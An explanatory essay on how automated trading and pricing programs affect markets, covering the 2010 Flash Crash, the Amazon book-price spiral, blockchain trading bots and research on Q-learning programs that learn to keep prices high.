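A group can understand something that no single member understands. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding, and requires that at least one member understand each part and that the others have good reason to trust that member. For this trust to be justified, institutions must be able to check performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. Most people's confidence in a bank's accounts depends on an arrangement like this.

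Understanding is asymmetric when one party can predict how the other will respond, while the other's best available picture of the first leads to systematically wrong predictions. There is no such asymmetry when two trading programs cannot predict each other, or when a program is so erratic that nobody can predict it, because no party has an advantage in either case.

Aspirin shows why a missing explanation need not matter. Doctors prescribed it from 1899, but scientists had no deeper account of how it worked until 1971. Brunnermeier counts it as understood all along, because the new account did not change how doctors prescribed it. But aspirin's effects are stable, and it cannot adapt to the people testing it or falsify the results, whereas a trading program may change with every update and might behave differently under test. Even aspirin was less settled than this suggests, because in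 the 1980s doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections. That further correct detail changed the answer to whether to give it to a feverish child.

His example of asymmetric understanding is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and professional commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and the asymmetry disappeared once experts had worked out the logic behind it.

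The example supports only part of the definition. It shows that AlphaGo evaluated the position better than people did, but asymmetric understanding also requires one side to anticipate the other's responses, and Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo handled badly. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so experts could study a move at leisure and decide whether it was good. A trader who makes money on a strange order may have been lucky, and the market may have changed by the time anyone works out the reasoning behind the order.

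### Bots in full view

On a public blockchain, anyone can download the record of transactions. The Ethereum blockchain also runs small programs called smart contracts, some of which are exchanges for digital tokens. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studies the bots that trade on these exchanges.

On November 15, 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typo. A bot could buy the token at the normal price and sell it to them in a single transaction, gaining about $267. Whichever bot offered the higher fee would normally go first, so two of them kept resubmitting the same trade with higher fees. One sent 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 in 12.1 seconds, although the contest was over in less than five seconds. The winner paid a fee of about $5.

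Almost none of this bidding appears on the blockchain, because the network discards a bid once a higher one replaces it. Daian and colleagues had to write their own monitoring software and run it on computers in several places, collecting 708 million observations in nine months. The trades themselves were fairly easy to interpret, since a bot's transaction specifies what it will buy and sell. The bots' owners, however, were identifiable only by their account addresses. People who had lost money through typing errors could see which address had taken it, and some left public messages there, including a request to send the money back.

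By Brunnermeier's definition, how well people understood this market depends on the question. A victim could find out which transaction took the money, but nobody could use the blockchain alone to tell how hard the bots competed or to predict what they would bid if the network changed how it ordered transactions. Daian and colleagues used the extra records to build a model of the bidding and confirmed some of its main features. They suspected that the bots were keeping fees down by cooperating without any agreement.

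The bots could see ordinary users' pending orders and get their own trades in first. This advantage came from speed and constant monitoring, and people could follow the trades afterwards. It therefore differs from asymmetric understanding, which persists only while people lack an adequate translation of the other side's decision rule.

### Does anyone need to understand a market?

Brunnermeier worries most about prices. People can learn from a price only if they can infer what caused it. Suppose that when traders hear good news about a company, they usually push its share price up by half of what the news is worth. If the price rises by $3, an outsider who knows this can infer that the news is worth about $6 a share. If the outsider knows only that the fraction is between a fifth and one, the news could be worth anything from $3 to $15. Once uninterpretable models determine the fraction,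 and keep changing it as they adapt to one another, the price may contain the information without anyone being able to extract it.

Brunnermeier also expects this to make markets less stable, because people hesitate to buy during a fall they cannot explain. He presents all this as a speculative worst case to prepare for, and bases several proposals for regulators and central banks on it. He offers no formal model of the price argument and no market data to support it.

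Hayek gave what is still the best reason to doubt that the loss of legibility matters. Suppose tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a mine has closed. Its price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin. Hardly any of them know the cause, and Hayek was impressed by "how little the individual participants need to know". He compared them to an engineer watching a few dials. On this view, nobody ever understood a whole market, and a market would work much less well if people had to understand it.

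The economist Raghuram Rajan raised a similar doubt at Jackson Hole in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, where he asked whether people are any easier to explain than AI. Finance already uses capital and collateral requirements to cope with decisions that nobody can explain. A lender can hold a borrower's bonds as security without knowing how the borrower thinks. Rajan also questioned whether people would be competing against AI, since both sides of a trade could use it.

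But the cause of a price rise sometimes does matter. *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets* (Sockin and Xiong, 2015) models manufacturers that all use one commodity, such as copper. A manufacturer should buy less copper if the price is high because a mine has closed, but perhaps more if the price is high because the world economy is booming, since it can then expect strong sales. Manufacturers that see only the price and some patchy information of their own have to guess the cause. They treat a high price partly as a sign of a boom, and under some conditions this leads them to buy more copper as its price rises. In the same way, when an unexpected glut lowers the price, manufacturers suspect a slump and cut their orders, and the price falls further.

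Sockin and Xiong point to a possible real case. In 2008, on the eve of a severe recession, the European Central Bank raised interest rates, and its reports cited high prices for oil and other commodities as a key reason.

This answers Hayek's claim that the cause makes no difference, but it does not show that machines make the problem worse. The model contains no opaque programs. Its manufacturers are rational and know how the market works, but they still misjudge the price because they cannot observe supply. That gives Rajan's doubt some support, since markets run by people were already hard to read in this way.

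A better reply comes from Hayek's own account. Most tin users need not know about the new demand or the closed mine, but some people must know about it directly and act on it. The market holds together, he wrote, because its members' "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". This is close to Brunnermeier's collective understanding, in which nobody understands the whole but somebody understands each part. Hayek's argument defeats the demand that a regulator, or anyone else, be able to survey an entire market. But it does not show that a market will hold together when some of its parts are learned decision rules that nobody understands, not even the firms that own them.

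How much it matters to know why a price moved depends on who is using the price. A factory that buys a little tin can simply respond to what it costs, and so can someone buying 100 shares to keep for twenty years. But a market maker deciding whether to buy during a crash has to judge whether the fall reflects bad news or a malfunction, and so does an exchange deciding whether to halt trading.

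## Failures that arise from interaction

A market can malfunction even when every program in it works as its owner intended. Such failures are emergent. They arise from how the programs respond to one another, so testing each program alone would not reveal them. In the spring of 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, raised the price of a biology book to more than $23 million.

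### Two sellers and a book about flies

A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Both sellers of new copies were large merchants with thousands of customer ratings. Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he kept reloading the page and worked out both sellers' pricing rules from the prices alone.

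About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and after *n* rounds the price was 1.268ⁿ times what it had been at the start. This is exponential growth, at about 27% a round, and it doubles the price in just under three rounds. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when the researcher found the listing. Ten rounds took it to $23,698,655.93, the peak, on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both sellers had then left the same rules running, the price would have passed its old peak after another 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

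Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its good ratings to attract an order, which it would fill by buying profnath's copy, so it needed a price well above profnath's. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have settled at once. The growth depended on the product of the two factors, which neither seller had chosen. If bordeebook had undercut profnath by the same 0.17%, the product would have been 0.9966 and both prices would have drifted down toward zero.

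A price cap in either program would have stopped the spiral. The episode did little harm because anyone who needed the book could buy a used copy. It was also slow and unusually legible. Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits, though he pointed out that a spiral among more than two sellers would have been harder to work out. A year earlier, a spiral involving thousands of trading accounts had ended within minutes.

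### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The Flash Crash began with a futures contract called the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market, or to insure against a fall, without trading 500 separate shares. One contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. The fullest official account is a joint report released almost five months later by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) published the report's summary.

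Investors were already worried about the Greek government's debts, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 2.5%. Orders waiting to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* repeated widespread reports that it was Waddell & Reed. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. For a sale at least as large within the previous year, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account, and the first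 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

HFTs and other short-term traders probably bought the first batches. The HFTs together accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis. They sold the same value of shares, or of SPY, a fund that also tracks the S&P 500, and so passed the selling on to the share market.

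From 2:41 through 2:44, the HFTs sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk, so they were competing with the fund for buyers. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, mostly buying and reselling. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes, and SPY fell with it.

Then buyers almost disappeared. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but finished with only about 200 more than they started with. They were quickly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7% in these few seconds. Orders to buy were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

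At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds because the next trade would have moved the price by 6.5 index points, above its limit of six. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. Some sellers held back and some buyers returned, and soon after trading resumed the price began to climb. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, when the price was already recovering rapidly. By 3:06 the price was nearly back to where it had been when the fund started selling.

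Individual shares had a second crisis just as the futures were recovering. Many market makers had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could assess the situation. Those people now had to decide whether the prices were real. Some suspected faulty data. Others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, or worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with half a position. Many market makers widened their spreads or offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could keep up with only a few securities.

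More orders reached the exchanges just as the market makers left. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. The fall in prices also triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price drops to a certain level. In some shares, the only bids and offers left were stub quotes, placeholders that market makers had posted at absurd prices to meet a duty to offer both to buy and to sell, so an order to sell at any price could go through at a penny. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

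More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled these after the close. Sales at half price stood because they didn't reach the 60% threshold. The Dow had fallen nearly 1,000 points but ended the day down 348.

Most of the programs involved did what their owners wanted. The HFTs kept their holdings small, and the market makers' safety pauses worked as designed, although so many pauses at once removed the buyers that everyone else was relying on. The fund's program is the doubtful case, because its owner could easily have given it a price limit. Tying sales to volume makes sense on an ordinary day, when high volume means plenty of willing buyers and a large seller can trade more without moving the price. On May 6,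 however, much of the volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought.

### How selling can feed on itself

The loop between the fund's sales and the market's volume works much like the one between the two booksellers. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself. If an HFT buys the contract and resells it to another HFT, who resells it to a pension fund, *m* is 3. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so the volume *V* in minute *t* is

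V(t) = B + 0.09 · m · V(t − 1)

If 0.09*m* is less than 1, each round of extra trading is smaller than the last, and volume settles at *B* ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*). Once *m* exceeds about 11, 0.09*m* is greater than 1, so each round is larger than the last and volume grows without limit. The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute if *B* and the starting volume are both 10,000.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
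|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts sold, *m* = 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 1,606 | 1,623 |
| Contracts sold, *m* = 15 | 900 | 2,115 | 3,755 | 5,970 | 8,959 | 12,995 |

The program needs about 47 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts when *m* is 5, but finishes in the eighth minute when *m* is 15. The instruction and the first minute are identical in both cases. Only the other traders' response differs, and the fund could not have known it in advance. In a real market, *m* would also change over time. It probably rises when long-term buyers hesitate, because short-term traders then have to pass contracts around for longer before someone keeps them.

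It isn't clear that the real market crossed the threshold. Over the 36 minutes of crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. In the model, volume settles at eight times *B* when 0.09*m* is 0.875, or *m* is about 9.7. Strong but stable feedback could therefore have produced the whole increase, and frightened investors were also trading more for their own reasons. The model also leaves out prices, so it can explain a rush of selling but not how far the price would fall.

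### What the fastest traders did

The best evidence on the HFTs comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which shares its main title with Aldrich's paper. The researchers had the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the time to the second, the buyer's and seller's accounts, and which side had accepted the other's price. Over 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. Nobody in this market has to register as a market maker, so the researchers sorted the accounts by how they traded.

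| Class | How an account qualified |
|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day but kept small positions |
| Market makers | The other accounts with this pattern |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Ended the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15% of their volume |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts in the day |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, probably including many arbitrageurs |

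Traders were classified as high-frequency traders (HFTs) or market makers based on their activity in the three days before the May 6 crash. If the classification had used trading on May 6 itself, an HFT that built up a large position that day would have been excluded from the HFT group, and HFTs would have looked steadier than they were.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared, second by second, how each class's holdings changed with the price. On the three normal days, market makers tended to buy while the price was falling and sell while it was rising, as textbooks describe. HFTs did the reverse. They normally accounted for 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a posted offer, but for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the best offer rose. Immediately after the rise, their share was 15%. The sniping of outdated quotes that Cramton and colleagues described would produce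 this pattern.

While prices were crashing on May 6, the way HFTs' holdings moved with the price did not change significantly overall, but the market makers' pattern did. Neither group took on unusually large positions. The HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups combined never held more than 6,000, whereas long-term investors had sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors had bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of this surplus.

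The same trading behavior can do more damage when conditions change. Buying or selling the last few contracts at a price speeds up a small price movement on a normal day, but it can deepen a fall when few buyers are left. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders (HFTs) had not triggered the 2010 Flash Crash but had made it worse. They added that the HFTs' holdings were too small for them to have caused or prevented the fall without trading very differently. The published version makes no causal claim from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

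The data also had limits. The fall lasted 13 minutes, a short time in which to detect a change statistically. The records covered completed trades but not cancelled orders, so an HFT that quietly withdrew its bids might have looked much the same as before. Even so, an inspector who had watched these 16 accounts from Monday to Wednesday, when there was no crash, would have seen much the same trading as on Thursday.

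### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff blamed a fund's large, badly designed sale in a market already under stress. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, read their report as showing "no one culprit". Researchers have since disagreed about the roles of the sale, the links between markets, the data traders received, and a trader in London.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, treat the fund partly as a victim. Arbitrageurs normally link the futures and share markets, so demand for shares indirectly creates demand for futures. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this link had broken before prices collapsed. The fund could then sell only to whoever was in the futures market. At the worst point, Yueshen writes in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), the E-mini was on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Such gaps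 normally closed within a fraction of a second.

They estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling too cheaply, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value. They call their evidence for the broken link suggestive, and the timing alone can't establish that it was a cause. The theory also doesn't explain why arbitrageurs stepped back. They may have already seen that the market was becoming dangerous, in which case the broken link was partly a symptom.

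Even how the fund sold is in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never accepted a posted bid and only placed offers for others to take, which would make it hard to blame the fund for pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading records, found that half of its orders were of this kind, with a price limit, and half were orders to sell at whatever price was available.

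Aldrich and colleagues found that, as the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started to reach traders later and later, mixing outdated prices with current ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data and returned when the labels cleared up the confusion, or the delay may simply have resulted from the frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues called the finding preliminary. The regulators' staff did not consider data delays a primary cause, but they found that uncertainty about data had influenced what traders did.

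In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On May 6, 2010, his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the book, 20% to 29% of all sell orders, according to the court order described by Hedgeweek. It changed these orders more than 81,000 times to keep them away from the current price, and almost none traded. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including May 6. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them find other offenders.

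His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. The argument that he did is that his orders added to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which helped drive buyers away. The timing fits this only loosely, because his program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. The orders could have contributed to that fall only by having already helped drive buyers away.

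Aldrich and colleagues tested the mechanism with a record of the order book accurate to the millisecond. Sarao's orders were several steps above the best offer, and the researchers found little or no relation between imbalances that far from the current price and later price changes. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and agreed with the regulators' original explanation. But they could not rule him out completely, because some firm's program might have withdrawn when it detected such an imbalance, and researchers have no access to the programs that were running that day.

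None of the main suspected causes had led to a crash like this at other times. The same fund company had sold at least as many contracts before, though more slowly. Sarao manipulated the market on at least eleven other days, and the high-frequency traders had traded in much the same way all week. So none of these was enough to cause the crash without the others or without the unusual conditions of that afternoon. It is much harder to tell which were necessary, because nobody can rerun the day without one of them.

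### Other sudden swings

On October 15, 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then went back up, with no news to account for it. Five US agencies examined the trading, including who had bought and sold. Their joint staff report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), describes a thinning order book and heavy automated trading but identifies no single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be a normal feature of automated markets.

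*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when a single share traded on Nasdaq made a sudden large move, HFTs on average traded against the move and so cushioned it. When several shares moved at once, HFTs added to the pressure. This fits what happened in the E-mini, since a firm that keeps its total holdings small can absorb a surplus in one share but not in the whole market. Studies based on Nasdaq's data cover only part of the trading, however. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that Nasdaq's own exchanges handled only about a third of the volume in Nasdaq-listed shares in 2010, so an HFT that was buying there could have been selling elsewhere.

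The rules of cryptocurrency exchanges create a feedback loop. A trader who bets with borrowed money leaves a deposit, and when losses have nearly used it up, the exchange's program closes the position. If the trader had bet on a rise, this means selling, which lowers the price and reduces what is left of other traders' deposits. On October 10, 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. A token designed to stay at $1 fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance was using prices from its own order book to value the token as a deposit, so the fall there forced further sales. The tariff threat would have lowered prices even without the loop, and it is unclear how much of the fall the loop caused.

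A fault in one firm's software can cause a large trading loss without any interaction between firms' programs. On August 1, 2012, the market maker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its technicians had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. On the eighth, orders meant for the new software activated a disused function, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled. Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders.

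Knight's program would have malfunctioned in any market, and the other firms' programs did nothing unusual. A test of the eighth server would have exposed the problem, whereas no test of a single program would have revealed the risk of the Flash Crash. Knight's staff still could not work out what was wrong while it was happening. When they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, the old function started running on those too.

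## Price coordination without an agreement

A $23 million price for a biology book is obviously a mistake, but a kettle at $17.80 looks normal, even if competition between the sellers would have brought it down to $14.73. Rival shops charge about the same, the price hardly moves from day to day, and the sellers have sent each other no messages for an investigator to find. Shoppers can't compare what they paid with the competitive price, because nobody charged it. A regulator could try to estimate that price, but would need to know the sellers' costs and how demand responds to price changes. Even a good estimate would not reveal why the actual price was higher.

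### Four causes of high prices

Two British poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The UK's competition authority fined one of them in 2016. The offence was the agreement itself, which the software made easier to carry out. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, writing for Competition Policy International, accept that algorithms can help a cartel in several ways without raising any new legal issue.

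Firms can coordinate prices tacitly, without any agreement. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's prices. Neither cuts its price, because the other would match the cut within the hour and both would earn less.

Prices can also rise without any cooperation, just because some sellers reprice faster than others. A shop whose slow system changes prices once a day gains little by undercutting a rival whose software responds in 90 seconds, so it acts in its own interest by not trying.

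Finally, competing sellers may take advice from one pricing program that has data from all of them. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the program's vendor as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the concern that the vendor lets the sellers collude without dealing with one another.

| Cause | Why prices stay high | What an investigator might find |
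|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Sellers promise not to undercut | Messages, witnesses |
| Tacit coordination | Sellers expect rivals to answer a price cut | Only the prices and the programs |
| Faster repricing | Undercutting a fast rival gains little | Different repricing speeds |
| Shared pricing program | One vendor advises rivals using their data | Contracts, data feeds |

### Programs that learned to charge more

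Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could learn tacit coordination by themselves, which had mostly been speculation until then. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market. Each program could charge one of 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. Its table held a score for each price in each of the 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores. Nobody told the programs how demand worked or instructed them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate.

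The main experiment used a weight of 0.15 on new results (α) and 0.95 on future profits (δ). If a price had a score of 6,000, earned $323 in a round and led to a situation whose best score was 6,100, its new score would be 0.85 × 6,000 + 0.15 × (323 + 0.95 × 6,100), or about 6,018. The programs chose prices at random at first, but the chance of a random choice fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

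To see what counts as a high price here, suppose the product is a kettle that costs the seller $10 and there are 100 potential customers per round. With Calvano and colleagues' demand formula on this scale, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x = e^((20 − price) ÷ 2.5)

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Economists define the competitive price as the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both shops would choose.

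| Both sellers charge | Sales each | Profit each | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.73 (competition) | 47 | $223 | 0% |
| $17.80 | 41 | $323 | 87% |
| $19.25 (monopoly) | 36 | $338 | 100% |

The profit gain in the last column measures how far profits have moved from competition toward monopoly:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

At a price of $17.80, sellers earn (323 − 223) ÷ (338 − 223), or 87%, of the extra profit they would earn at the monopoly price. Yet $17.80 is only 68% of the way from the competitive price of $14.73 to the monopoly price of $19.25. Sellers can collect most of the extra profit without charging the full monopoly price because profits change little near that price.

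Over 1,000 sessions, the programs reached an average profit gain of 85%. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the gain stayed between 70% and 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High profits alone do not prove coordination, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to undercut for one round, and then let both continue as they had learned. In the kettle market, the best one-round undercut against a rival at $17.80 is about $16.05, which earns $355 instead of $323. In the next round, both programs dropped their prices to about $15.40. At that price each earns about $250, so one round of low prices costs the program that undercut $73, more than twice the $32 it gained. Prices then climbed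 back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut ended up worse off.

Tacit coordination should be impossible for sellers that can't remember a price cut or don't care about future profits. The profit gain was indeed small for programs without memory. It also fell to 16% when programs gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), and up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could be an artifact of allowing only 15 prices.

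### Was it really punishment?

An October 2026 reanalysis casts doubt on the explanation for the high prices, though not on the prices themselves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind of program and then switched learning off. When they forced one program to undercut, the other's price fell in 1,013 pairs, as in the original experiment. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other's price also fell, in 960 pairs. Cutting prices when a rival raises its own would not help keep prices high, so the cuts that follow undercutting may not be a deterrent either.

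The return to high prices was also uninformative, because in 914 pairs prices ended up at the same prices from all 225 possible situations and so would have recovered from any disturbance. Undercutting for one round was rarely profitable, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable series of prices against each trained program and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never learned to price this way.

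Calvano and colleagues had some evidence against such a mechanical reading. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. A system that was only returning to its resting point would be unlikely to do this. The researchers also checked how much a program could gain by changing its behavior and found an average shortfall of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but they describe it as the loss from a single step. Their own calculation also lets the cheater plan all its later prices.

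The theory of Q-learning in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) draws on other researchers' distinction between "genuine" collusion, which a system of rewards and punishments sustains, and "spurious" collusion, which occurs when the programs have merely missed a chance to profit by undercutting. Shoppers pay the same in both cases. But Calvano and colleagues had argued that firms would soon drop programs that grossly failed to maximize profit, and a missed gain of 17.5% is a good reason to drop one. If the 2026 result holds more widely, a cleverer rival should be able to break high prices from this kind of learning more easily than the original experiment suggested.

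### A century of practice

The programs also learned slowly. At the midpoint of the settings tested, prices took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with German petrol stations, which change prices about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But training does not transfer well to new opponents. When they paired each trained program with one it had not trained against, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired unfamiliar programs with learning switched off, the price advantage shrank by 80%. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original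 learning time, but that still took tens of thousands of rounds, or more than a year if prices are set hourly. Time is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where a round can last a fraction of a second, and researchers have simulated similar coordination among AI traders.

Another objection is that real markets are more complicated than the simulations. Calvano and colleagues tested several complications, but only one at a time. The profit gain was 70% to 80% when demand varied at random, 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and just under 60% when a competitor entered and left unpredictably. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a literature review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and cites work in which enough random experimentation prevented collusion altogether. The simulations therefore show that coordination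 is possible without an agreement, but not whether it happens in real markets.

### Petrol stations and online shops

Researchers who study real markets can see the prices but usually not the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but nobody had published a list of the stations that bought it. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter if several measures of its pricing behavior showed sudden, lasting changes within about four weeks of each other. Roughly 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

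Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because a new housing estate is about to bring in customers, in which case its margins would have risen anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's chain to predict adoption at that station, since a head office is unlikely to choose software for a whole chain because of one housing estate.

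Assad and colleagues reported that margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, rose only at stations with a local competitor. This suggests that the software was not merely better at estimating demand, which should have helped stations without competitors too. In an earlier version of the study, a CESifo working paper, they reported that in places with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

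This pattern fits tacit coordination better than a pure speed advantage, which should raise prices even if only one station has fast software. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to guess which stations used an algorithm and could not inspect what any of the programs had learned.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when sellers compete as hard as they can. For a 2019 draft, they recorded the prices of over-the-counter drugs every hour at five large online retailers. They could tell without access to the software that the retailers had different pricing technology, because some could change prices much more often than others. Small sellers can also buy faster repricing. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown cited a vendor that charged $249 a month to respond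 to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly repricing.

The kettle market shows how speed can raise prices. Suppose one seller sets its price in the morning and the other's software immediately picks the most profitable response. If the slow seller charges the competitive $14.73, so does the fast one, and each earns $223. But if the slow seller charges $16.40, the fast one's best response is about $15.45. The slow seller then earns $237 and the fast one $295, while customers pay more at either shop. Neither seller has threatened the other, and neither program needs to remember yesterday's prices.

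On online marketplaces, pricing software seems to have lowered prices at first. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff examined products for which at least one merchant used a repricing tool, so there was less guesswork about algorithm use than in Germany. Merchants that adopted such a tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Merchants then developed "resetting" strategies, regularly raising their prices in the hope that competitors would follow. These strategies leave a recognizable pattern in the price record.

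Suppose two sellers' programs undercut each other by a cent at a time until the price of a kettle has fallen from $24.99 to $18. One program then raises its price back to $24.99. The other, which nobody has reprogrammed, still follows its rule of charging a cent less than its rival, so it raises its price by almost $7, to $24.98. The undercutting then starts again.

When a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Musolff's model implies that the average price over a resetting cycle would be the monopoly price. These cycles were still rare in the data, however, so pricing tools may well have lowered prices overall across the markets studied up to then. Fisher (2025), writing in a magazine of the American Antitrust Institute, argues that price cuts from algorithms are short-lived, which fits the markets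 where merchants adopted resetting but is too strong as a general rule.

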